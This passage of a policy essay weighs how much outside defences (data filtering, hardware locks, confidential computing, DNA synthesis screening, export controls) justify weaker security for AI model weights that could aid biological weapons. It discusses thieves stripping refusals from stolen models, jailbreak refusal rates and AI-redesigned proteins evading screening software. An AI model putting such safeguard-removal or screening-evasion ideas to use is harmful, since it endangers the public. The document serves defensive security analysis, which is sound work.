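Suppression made recovery take three times as much work in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest, where unlearning increased the work by only about half. This is encouraging, particularly because suppression's advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what Glarou and Jaggi originally used to train the model. We also can't compare their figures with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered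 one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked a larger model questions about biological threats.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another method, which steers knowledge of a subject into a particular set of parameters during training so that the developer can delete those parameters. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to knowledge of other subjects than filtering did. As Maiwald and colleagues note, the developer can also keep a complete version for trusted users. A thief will want that version, so any company that keeps an unfiltered copy has to protect it as if it had done no filtering.

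### How much would a thief have to pay?

Experiments so far have used models far smaller than the ones most worth stealing. Maiwald and colleagues found that a 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the computing needed for recovery by a factor of 32 to 83. If that trend continued up to a trillion parameters, recovery would cost roughly $40,000 to $400,000 at the same prices. This estimate gives only a sense of scale, because it is a very long extrapolation from protein models.

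On RAND's scale, an amateur with $1,000 couldn't afford to undo tamper resistance, but an OC3 criminal group with $1 million could, as could the stronger attackers that SL3 security isn't meant to stop. Tamper resistance would therefore most hinder poorer people who get the weights through a later leak. But only one person has to pay to restore the model, because they can then share the restored copy.

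A developer can still account for filtering when it measures how dangerous the model is. It should test a copy that has had its refusals removed, has been trained further on the subject that was filtered out, and has access to relevant documents. If that copy still can't give meaningful help with a weapon, the model is less dangerous and so needs less protection. Reducing the protection again because of the filtering would count the filtering twice.

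### Tying a model to a chip

A hardware lock leaves the model's knowledge intact but tries to make the file useless on unauthorised machines. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft locks from hard ones. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other chips, for example by tuning it to a number format that few chips support. A hard lock scrambles the weights using a fingerprint of the authorised device, such as tiny differences in how it does arithmetic. The device unscrambles the weights as it runs the model, and without the fingerprint the model produces nonsense.

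In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a lock for large generative models. It shuffles important values inside one part of the model, and only a chip holding the secret key can put them back in order. The idea is attractive because the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation with a 7,168-bit key, and a company could apply it to an existing model without retraining it.

But the design assumes that the attacker can't read the key from the chip or run an unauthorised model on it. Clifford and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who have physical access to an authorised device, and say that none of their locks provides security on its own. These assumptions may not hold against a state that can get hold of the chips. Li and colleagues also lock the model only after training, so an unlocked original exists somewhere in the company, and the lock doesn't protect against an employee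 who copies it.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave their lowest rating for technological readiness to both hardware-specific models and models that nobody can fine-tune. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses a more drastic option, in which a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip. A thief would have to steal the chip to get that copy, but the developer would still have to protect or destroy the file it gave the manufacturer.

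Companies can already buy a related protection called confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area of the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that this slowed text generation by only 4–7%. Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the graphics chip's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that they do. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that they sit there unencrypted behind access controls, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. A company that worries about intruders in its data centre should check which is true of its own chips.

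Confidential computing makes it harder to obtain a usable copy of the weights but gives no protection once a thief has one. It helps a company reach the required security level, so it can't also be a reason to lower that level.

### Good safeguards online make theft worse

The impressive results that companies publish for their online safeguards do not mean that their models need less protection from theft.

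Refusals and classifiers can work very well online and still do nothing about a stolen copy of the model. Suppose they block 99% of harmful requests. If people who want help with weapons send the company's model 1,000 requests a year, they get 10 answers. A thief who strips the refusals from a stolen copy and runs it without the classifiers would get answers to all 1,000 requests.

Suppose the company decides its safeguards are so good that it can accept a 10% chance of theft this year instead of 5%. The expected number of answers from a stolen copy rises from 50, which is already five times the number from the online service, to 100. The total rises from 60 to 110. Improving the safeguards to block 99.9% of requests would prevent only nine more answers online. Carrying out an attack takes much more than an answer, but no improvement to the online service could make up for the extra risk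 of theft in this example.

If safeguards block a share *b* of harmful requests, a thief who removes them gets 1/(1 − *b*) times as many answers to those requests as an online user. That is twice as many when the safeguards block half the requests, and 100 times as many when they block 99%. At the refusal rates in OpenAI's jailbreak test, a thief who removed every refusal would get about 2.4 times as many answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 12 times as many from Astra. Better safeguards also give people more reason to look for a stolen copy, because they can no longer get what they want online.

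A low chance of theft doesn't make a stolen copy any less dangerous. A company could still argue that theft is much less likely than a jailbreak, and Anthropic argued along these lines when it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security should stop. This may be a good reason to spend the next million dollars on classifiers, but the argument weakens as the classifiers improve, because theft then accounts for more of the remaining risk.

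## Which thieves the defences constrain: criminals, terrorists and states

A DNA screening law still applies after a model is stolen, but it hinders only people who have to buy DNA from a firm that screens. So a developer also needs to ask whether any outside defence constrains the people who could steal the weights, or those who might get the weights from them.

### The mismatch argument

With some kinds of misuse, the people who would gain most from a stolen model are the least able to steal it. A model that answers beginners' questions could help a cult with two biology graduates a great deal, while a state institute with several hundred weapons scientists can ask its own staff. But the institute's government also has an intelligence service to steal the model, and the cult has to get past a company's security team by itself. If most cases are like this, SL3 security stops the thieves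 the model would help, and the only thieves who get through are those it wouldn't help, so SL4 adds a lot of cost and prevents few attacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) relied on this reasoning. Its ASL-3 security standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. It left out state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic excluded them because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

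Tying the exclusion of states to a test is better than assuming they have nothing to gain. If a team of trained virologists does no better with the model than without it, a state programme probably gains little either, but if the team does much better, the reason for excluding states no longer holds. Google also argues for stopping at SL2+ for weapons help because the likely thieves are weak, but it didn't attach such a test.

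The mismatch is a claim about how much a model helps different people, not an outside defence that stops anyone from doing harm. It complements outside defences, though, because they are weakest against states, which are the users we can worry about less according to the mismatch argument.

The argument also covers fewer dangers than it first seems to. It works for a model that spreads knowledge experts already have, but not for one that speeds up AI research or finds unknown software flaws. Such a model is most useful to whoever has the most computers and hackers, and these are largely the states most able to steal it.

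### Why civilian controls barely constrain a state

DNA screening works because the supplier can refuse the customer. A state can make DNA in its own laboratories and produce many of its own materials. If it regulates dangerous purchases, it can license its own orders and exempt its own staff.

The Soviet Union did all this on a huge scale. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one around the new biotechnologies (Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, 2016). The Ministry of Defence ran the bigger and more secret part. A civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the research and development, and the Ministry of Agriculture ran its own programme aimed at animals and crops. Any civilian regulator would have answered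 to the same government as the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes the resulting capabilities as far beyond those of any other known programme.

Iraq was poorer and had to import much of what it needed, so its history is better evidence about controls on buying. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that investigated Iraq's weapons, found that the weapons programmes generally bought through the agencies that supervised them, while the chemical weapons programme could buy directly. When international trade rules tightened, Iraq began to order through legitimate organisations, such as its state body for oil refining, which handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme. A supplier who checked this customer would have found a real oil organisation with an ordinary reason to buy chemical equipment.

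The programmes also shared resources. According to UNMOVIC, Muthanna, the main chemical weapons site, housed the biological research group at first and supplied it with staff, equipment and buildings. Monitoring only biological purchases would not detect such support. Iraq built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, without foreign contractors and bought equipment for it in the names of other Iraqi organisations. Foreign governments did not identify the plant as a weapons site before the 1991 Gulf war, and the coalition never bombed it.

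These programmes are decades old, but in its compliance report for 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia and North Korea still have offensive biological weapons programmes. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet programme rather than dismantling it, and in 2024 was still renovating a military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It also says North Korea can genetically engineer biological products.

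The findings on Iran and China are weaker. The State Department says Iran keeps the option of turning legitimate health and defence research into a weapons capability, although it is unknown whether Iran's leaders have ordered this. The department raises concerns about Chinese military research on toxins and says it can't tell whether China ever eliminated its historical programme. It also thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools for work with biological weapons applications. A state that can do this can get some help from AI without stealing a model, so the question for a developer is how much more help a stolen model would give.

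These are one government's judgements about its rivals. China says it has never had an active biological weapons programme (Arms Control Association, *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*). In 2021 a Russian spokeswoman dismissed an earlier American compliance report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). A developer can't settle these disputes, but it doesn't need to, because DNA screening by private firms would do very little to stop Russia from having a programme, whether or not it has one today.

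### What does restrain states

The limits on states come mostly from other states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which 189 countries have joined, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes creating a body to assess compliance. Members are supposed to send each other a declaration every year. The State Department counts more than 110 declarations in 2024, when the convention had 186 members. North Korea has sent none since 1990, when it reported that it had nothing to declare.

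The treaty also came into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a member, and the Soviet programme carried on. The ban may still have deterred other governments, but we can't count the ones that never started a programme. It also forces governments that cheat to work in secret, which makes it harder for them to buy equipment and recruit scientists. But a company deciding how well to guard its model weights shouldn't rely on a treaty that a large state broke for years.

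Controls on purchases can constrain a state much more when outsiders run them and can inspect its factories. In Iraq, the UN monitored imports and exports of items with both civilian and military uses. UNMOVIC (2006) judged that this gave a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not diverted them to banned work. But Iraq accepted this monitoring after losing a war, and a state strong enough to steal weights from a leading AI company is unlikely to face anything similar.

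Export controls can also work without inspectors, at least against a programme that depends on imports. In 1988 Iraq tried to buy large fermentation equipment abroad for its Al Hakam plant, but the suppliers' governments refused export licences. Iraq then used equipment it already had, so the refusal limited the programme without ending it. Even large states may depend on foreign suppliers for some things. The State Department thinks China probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and in 2024 the United States sanctioned three organisations and two individuals for procuring items for Russian military institutes that work on chemical and biological weapons. Of the outside defences, export controls have the best claim to constrain a state, though they constrain a poor and isolated state far more than a rich one.

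Deterrence and fear of an outbreak at home discourage governments from using biological weapons. The victim might retaliate, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, so there is good reason to expect few biological attacks by states. But these risks do less to stop governments from developing the weapons. The Soviet programme continued even after anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people nearby. Deterrence also depends on the victim finding out who attacked.

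None of these restraints stops a state from stealing a model, and a developer can't do much to strengthen them. They also constrain the state's own weapons programme much more than they constrain anyone the state gives the model to.

### Onward leak

The mismatch argument holds if a state steals a model and never lets a copy out. But after the theft, the model is only as secure as the least careful organisation that has a copy. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models take up terabytes, which is large for a download but fits on a few hard drives that an employee could carry out and sell.

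Digital weapons have leaked from a state before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believe came from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry attack used one of them and spread to British hospitals. The American and British governments eventually blamed North Korea. If an agency as skilled as the NSA couldn't keep its tools secret, it would be optimistic to expect every government that steals a model to keep it secret.

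The end of the Soviet Union caused a similar worry about biological weapons. The United States paid for programmes to keep Soviet expertise and materials from spreading to other countries, and American participants told the Congressional Research Service that the relationships they built with former Soviet scientists might help greatly. This approach works on people because a scientist with a salary and colleagues has less reason to move abroad. It would work much less well for weights, because one person can secretly copy them without leaving their job.

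A low yearly chance of a leak adds up. Suppose small groups have a 2% chance of stealing a model themselves, and a state has a 20% chance of stealing it as soon as it is finished. If the state's copy then has a 3% chance of leaking to such a group each year, the chance that it leaks within ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. This raises the chance that a small group gets the model from 2% to 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.26), or about 7%. Most of that 7% comes from the state's theft, which the small groups could not have carried out themselves.

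These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the yearly chance of a leak. A state that has stolen a leading model has strong reasons to hide it, to keep its advantage and avoid punishment. But Anthropic left states out of its ASL-3 standard based on what the excluded groups could do with the model themselves. Testing a model on expert virologists can't show whether a state would let a copy leak to a cult.

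Companies that steal weights may be worse than spies at keeping the theft secret. On 19 October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI technology, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the allegation and credited investment in research. Trade secrets need not include weights, but a company that did steal weights would probably want to build products with them, which would give more staff and servers access to them. It might also publish a modified version, as many developers do with their own models.

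### Proxies, middling states and cheaper theft

A state may also deliberately pass a model on to an armed group it supports. This is risky because the group could turn on its sponsor, and the victims of an attack might blame the sponsor and retaliate. A cautious sponsor could run the model on its own computers and answer the group's questions without handing over the file. But supplying a file is easier to deny than supplying a missile, and a sponsor willing to share a model may also be willing to share DNA and laboratory space. In that case, civilian controls don't protect against the group any better than against the sponsor.

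The mismatch argument also overlooks the many states that fall between weak groups that need help and strong states that don't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has a threshold for helping such states, CBRN-4, which is higher than its threshold for helping people with basic technical training. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that already have expert teams, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states but which Anthropic had not yet specified in detail.

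Anthropic's 2026 policy focuses on novel weapons instead, but the older threshold marks the point at which the mismatch no longer holds. Biological weapons need less industrial equipment than nuclear ones and depend more on skilled people, and Iraq had to build its programme with a limited pool of qualified scientists. A good model would give a country in Iraq's position the expertise it lacked, but the country would still have to get equipment past export controls.

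North Korea is the clearest example today of a state that could both steal a model and benefit from it. The State Department says North Korea continues to improve its biological capabilities by buying equipment and working with other countries on science. It is also skilled at getting inside foreign companies. Steptoe lists action against schemes in which North Korean IT workers take remote jobs under false identities. Someone hired this way doesn't need to break in, and SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders.

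Theft may also get easier for weak groups. RAND describes an OC4 operation as 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. If AI tools did nine-tenths of that work, ten people could do the rest for about $1 million, which is close to RAND's description of a crime syndicate. This comparison leaves out things that software can't easily replace, such as agents who can recruit an employee and a government that won't arrest the hackers. Defenders can also use the same tools. But in 2025 Anthropic counted about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, distinguished partly by their ability to exploit unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can do this too. A company that relies on that count should recheck it whenever models get much better at hacking.

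### Matching thieves with users

A developer has to consider thieves and users separately, because security constrains whoever steals the weights, while outside defences constrain whoever uses them. The grid below covers biological weapons, and the defences it considers are civilian controls such as DNA screening, plus export controls where a state depends on imports. "Open" means that these defences could justify lower security if they prove strong enough. "Doubtful" means that they might constrain the user but the developer would have trouble showing it. "Closed" means that they don't constrain the user enough to justify lower security.

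| Who steals the weights | Used by an independent small group | Used by a group with a state sponsor | Used by a moderately resourced state | Used by a leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or insiders | Open: the group must still get past civilian controls | Closed: the sponsor can supply what the controls withhold | Doubtful: export controls may slow a programme that needs imports | Closed: the state can supply itself |
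| A moderately resourced state | Doubtful: the leak may come years later and without warning | Closed: the sponsor can supply the materials too | Doubtful: export controls may slow a programme that needs imports | Closed: the state can supply itself |
| A leading state | Doubtful: the leak may come years later and without warning | Closed: the sponsor can supply the materials too | Closed: the leading state can send equipment along with the model | Closed: the state can supply itself |

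A closed cell doesn't mean that every model needs SL5. Testing might show that a leading state's programme would gain nothing from a particular model, but then the test result would justify the lower security level, rather than an outside defence.

The grid also suggests that civilian controls justify some discounts better than others. Moving a model from SL4 to SL3 mainly lets in state thieves, and neither state row in the grid has an open cell. Moving it from SL3 to SL2 mainly lets in criminals and insiders, since SL3 wasn't meant to keep out a serious state operation. Good DNA screening could therefore support the move from SL3 to SL2 more easily than the move from SL4 to SL3, for which a developer would need evidence that state programmes gain little from the model and a reason to think that a state's stolen copy won't leak.

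## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

DNA screening is the outside defence most likely to justify weaker protection for a model that helps with biological weapons, if any can, because it could stop a small group without state backing. Whether it would do so today depends on how many suppliers screen, how well they do it, and how many routes to a weapon don't involve ordering DNA.

### Why a DNA order is a chokepoint

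Anyone who wanted to work with a virus once needed a sample of it, but in 2002 microbiologists made the poliovirus genome from scratch. It cost them $300,000, and the same material now costs less than $1,000, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from an American think tank. The US health department concluded in the Federal Register (2023) that people who wish to do harm no longer need direct access to the natural agents.

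Laboratories usually order long stretches of DNA from a company, which receives the sequence as text, makes the molecule and ships it. The guide reports that several months of work with research partners compared more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA orders. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. A supplier also learns much more from a DNA order than from the sale of a petri dish, because the order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies in the world sell it.

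This claim covers only engineered pandemics, which are one kind of biological attack. IFP also says that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so every known attack used other means. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Google's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds cover weapons in general, including existing kinds, so a model could cross them by helping with an attack that involves no order to a DNA supplier.

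### How a supplier checks an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his own DNA company and others screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA. Many customers whose orders are flagged will have good reasons for them. The US Centers for Disease Control, for example, built a synthetic Ebola virus to test treatments more quickly, and a supplier that refused every match would hinder such work.

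The American government's 2024 screening framework covered both the DNA ordered and the customer, according to a summary for suppliers by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The summary said suppliers should examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using software of their choice. To approve a customer, they had to confirm that the person belonged to a legitimate institution, had a legitimate need for the DNA and raised no red flags. They also had to check the institution's legal standing and its reasons for using synthetic DNA.

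The sequence check is cheap, and free tools exist for it. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate.

A supplier that refuses dangerous orders but tells nobody provides much less protection than one that also reports them, because the customer can still try another company. Authorities who receive a report can stop the customer, and good records can help investigators trace the DNA after an attack.

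Most current screening software checks whether an order resembles any sequence in a database of known dangerous ones. It can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles none of them, because two proteins can do the same job with quite different sequences. Software could instead predict what the DNA would do inside a living thing, but this is harder because biologists don't know what many sequences do. A wrong prediction either lets through something dangerous or holds up a harmless order.

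American policy has been moving towards screening by function for several years. Under the health department's 2023 guidance, screening should expand from regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, as knowledge and methods improve. The federal standard was due to make this change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote for the legal news service Law360 that the promised guidance on how to apply it had not appeared.

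AI is producing more sequences that have no close natural relative. Hindustan Times reports an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. But according to IFP, some AI-designed viruses of this kind differ enough from known ones that they would count as new species, and a database of known threats is a poor guide to those.

### The American policy of November 2026

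On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. The fullest account of its terms is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The policy requires organisations and people who receive federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory), only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, sets the technical standards.

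| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length screened | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | The supplier chooses | NIST must verify it |
| Proof of compliance | Mostly the supplier's own word | NIST tests suppliers and screening tools by playing the attacker |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covers their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised |
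| Reports to the authorities | From suppliers | From suppliers, and directly from screening tools when they flag an order |

Certified suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it won't be in full force until October 2027.

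These are improvements, particularly NIST's tests, which could eventually give a developer evidence that doesn't depend on suppliers' own assurances. But the policy binds people who buy DNA with federal research funding, and someone planning an attack with a stolen model is unlikely to be one of them. The rules hinder that person only if suppliers also screen customers without federal funding, and NTI says nothing requires them to.

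The May 2025 executive order called for extending the rules to people without federal funding, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted. But the final policy only "encourages" suppliers to apply it to all orders.

Many suppliers may screen even the orders they aren't required to, because it is simpler to run one procedure for everyone. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also expects access to the American market to spread screening abroad without a treaty. This incentive works on suppliers that want federally funded customers. A company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would benefit from finding such a company.

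Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified praise, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the change from voluntary to verified screening as solid progress, but worries that NIST has much to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but objects that some of its wording is vague, that the 50-nucleotide minimum still leaves a gap, and that it covers only federally funded researchers.

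Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use, but doesn't require them to. She also notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and would like more money to go to vaccines and hospital preparedness.

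Supporters of screening concede much of this. NTI shares Endy's concern about money, because the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. It adds that a later administration could rewrite the policy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) agree with Esvelt that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough because of laboratory advances. Their organisation, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, is supporting work on screening shorter pieces and securing benchtop machines. But they know of nobody who works full-time on the machines, so that part of the problem seems unlikely to be solved soon.

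### Bills in Congress and rules in other countries

American screening began as a private effort. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes its history since the poliovirus synthesis as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, which they updated in 2017, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Gammack, whose company follows such a procedure, calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Suppliers that screen pay for staff, delay some orders and turn others away, so a competitor that does not screen may win their customers.

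This is why some suppliers want the government to regulate them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June, also called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Its signatories included life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. IFP lists David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among its supporters.

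The main proposal in Congress is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, and both bills were still pending in mid-November.

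NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027, with binding rules to follow within a year. Even on that schedule, suppliers might not have to comply until 2028. California's AB 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, but Gammack argues that differing state laws would be hard to administer and could easily be evaded.

Other governments are at various stages of making rules on screening. The table gives IFP's count of the gene-length suppliers based in each place, and the state of the rules there.

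| Place | Share of suppliers | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | Leading suppliers have taken significant voluntary steps; wider progress needs work with government and industry |
| United States | 25% | Binding on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027; bills to bind all suppliers are pending |
| European Union | 11% | The proposed Biotech Act includes screening |
| United Kingdom, New Zealand and everywhere else | 31% | The UK has guidance and has named mandatory screening a priority; New Zealand has introduced legislation |

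In June 2026 IFP wrote that no government had yet put a screening mandate into effect. A country without one may still have severe laws against biological weapons. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* lists offences that carry life imprisonment, along with rules that require permission to put synthetic DNA into an organism. These laws may deter an attacker who expects to get caught, but they don't make a supplier screen an order before shipping it.

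### How well does screening work?

IFP judges that voluntary screening hasn't reached a critical mass of suppliers. Its writers had a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. A larger test in 2025 suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks.

Experts argued fiercely about that test's methods. IFP says that several unpublished studies, done with extensive help from industry and government, confirmed the general finding. Outsiders can't check them, and IFP wants more spending on screening, so it has a reason to stress screening's weaknesses. Still, it would be strange to lower a model's security because of a defence that its own supporters say doesn't work well enough yet.

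An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. The researchers ran their tests entirely on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times reports that screening companies released fixes before the study was published.

This episode is encouraging in one respect, because screening software can improve each year while a stolen model stays the same unless the thief improves it. But the people who found this flaw were researchers with good reason to help fix it, whereas a thief who found one would keep it secret. A fix also protects only the suppliers that install it, so an AI developer would need to know what share of dangerous redesigns gets past the software suppliers are running.

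AI can also weaken screening in ways other than sequence design. Monrad and colleagues warn that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. They are generally optimistic about screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped, which they think may happen one day. This is a serious problem for weight security because the stolen model itself may make screening easier to defeat. Tests in which people place suspicious orders without AI help could therefore make screening look stronger than it would be after a theft.

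Gammack and IFP disagree about how many suppliers need to screen before it makes much difference. Gammack says that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP argues that partial coverage can deter attackers as well as block them, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen has to risk an investigation with every order.

IFP compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars, so even a small risk per car adds up, whereas someone planning a single attack may need only a few successful orders. IFP's modelling with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande also suggests that DNA screening needs far more than 2% coverage. In the model,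 raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieved almost nothing. The benefits grew quickly above 50–60%, and IFP expects a meaningful reduction in risk at about 70–80%.

It has therefore set a target for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers and benchtop manufacturers screening both orders and customers, with 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order, an attacker who picks a supplier at random will fail 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. If a refusal had no other consequence, a second independent attempt would raise the attacker's chance of success from 28% to 1 − 0.72², or about 48%. Much of the benefit at 80% coverage must therefore come from deterrence and from reports that lead to an investigation. These effects are also the hardest to measure, because there are so few known attackers.

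Reaching 80% would be hard because suppliers are spread across many countries. The United States and the European Union together have 36% of the companies IFP counts, and adding China brings the total to 69%. Even if all of these companies screened, more than a third of those elsewhere would also have to screen to reach 80%. Some of those elsewhere already do so voluntarily, but American law alone can't bring screening anywhere near the level at which benefits are large in IFP's model.

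### What screening justifies today

DNA screening doesn't currently justify a lower security level for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It probably slows some amateurs and small groups that need to buy gene-length DNA and happen to choose a careful supplier, and it gives the authorities a chance to notice them. But suppliers have done poorly in tests, so it's impossible to say that such a group would usually fail, and the new American rules won't apply in full for almost a year.

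A law that takes effect in 2028 can't prevent an attack in 2027, so a developer choosing a security level now has to account for the years before the law applies.

Even excellent screening would leave several routes open. An attacker may use a natural sample or an existing stock, or alter DNA without ordering a new gene. Benchtop machines sold before the new rules can make DNA without a supplier, and a state can make it in its own laboratories. These routes may demand more laboratory skill or access to guarded material, but screening doesn't create those obstacles. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on some of these routes, covering contract laboratories, automated laboratories and live pathogens.

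A developer who wants to cite screening as a reason to move a model from SL3 to SL2 should therefore ask for evidence about the particular attack the model makes easier. If that attack doesn't require synthetic DNA, even 100% coverage wouldn't justify the move. If it does, IFP's 80% is a sensible minimum for the share of suppliers that screen, provided that the figure counts companies rather than sales and includes those outside the United States. A percentage of sales could be much higher, because a few large firms that screen may sell most of the world's DNA while dozens of small ones ship without checking.

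The developer would also need recent test results showing that suppliers catch at least 90% of dangerous orders when testers can use the model with its refusals removed. IFP opposes public lists of which suppliers screen, because attackers could read them too. An official tester such as NIST could instead share overall results with the developer confidentially. But NIST's tests under the November policy cover only suppliers that seek certification, so somebody would still have to test the rest.

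## Laboratory skill, materials and equipment as barriers to biological weapons

Someone who gets the DNA for a dangerous virus still has to turn it into a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway. An attacker also has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, weaponise it and release it. These steps are all hard, so a developer may be tempted to treat the difficulty as a defence.

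A step can be difficult without being a chokepoint, where someone can turn the attacker away and call the police. Anyone taught well enough can get through a step that is only difficult, and a stolen model might provide that teaching.

| Obstacle | Who can refuse? | Can it justify a discount? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | Nobody | No, because a model may teach it |
| Samples of controlled pathogens | Licensed laboratories and suppliers | Only for attacks that need such a sample |
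| Ordinary laboratory equipment | Mostly nobody, though governments control some exports | Only against programmes that depend on imports |
| Laboratory work for hire | The laboratory, if it checks customers and their experiments | Perhaps, if such checks are standard |
| Production and delivery | Nobody directly, though police or inspectors may notice | No, because a model may help with parts of it |

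The difficulty of laboratory work still matters when a developer measures uplift. If people with the model fail in the laboratory as often as people without it, the model isn't much help and needs less protection. As with data filtering, the developer shouldn't then count that difficulty again as a defence.

### Skill that instructions leave out

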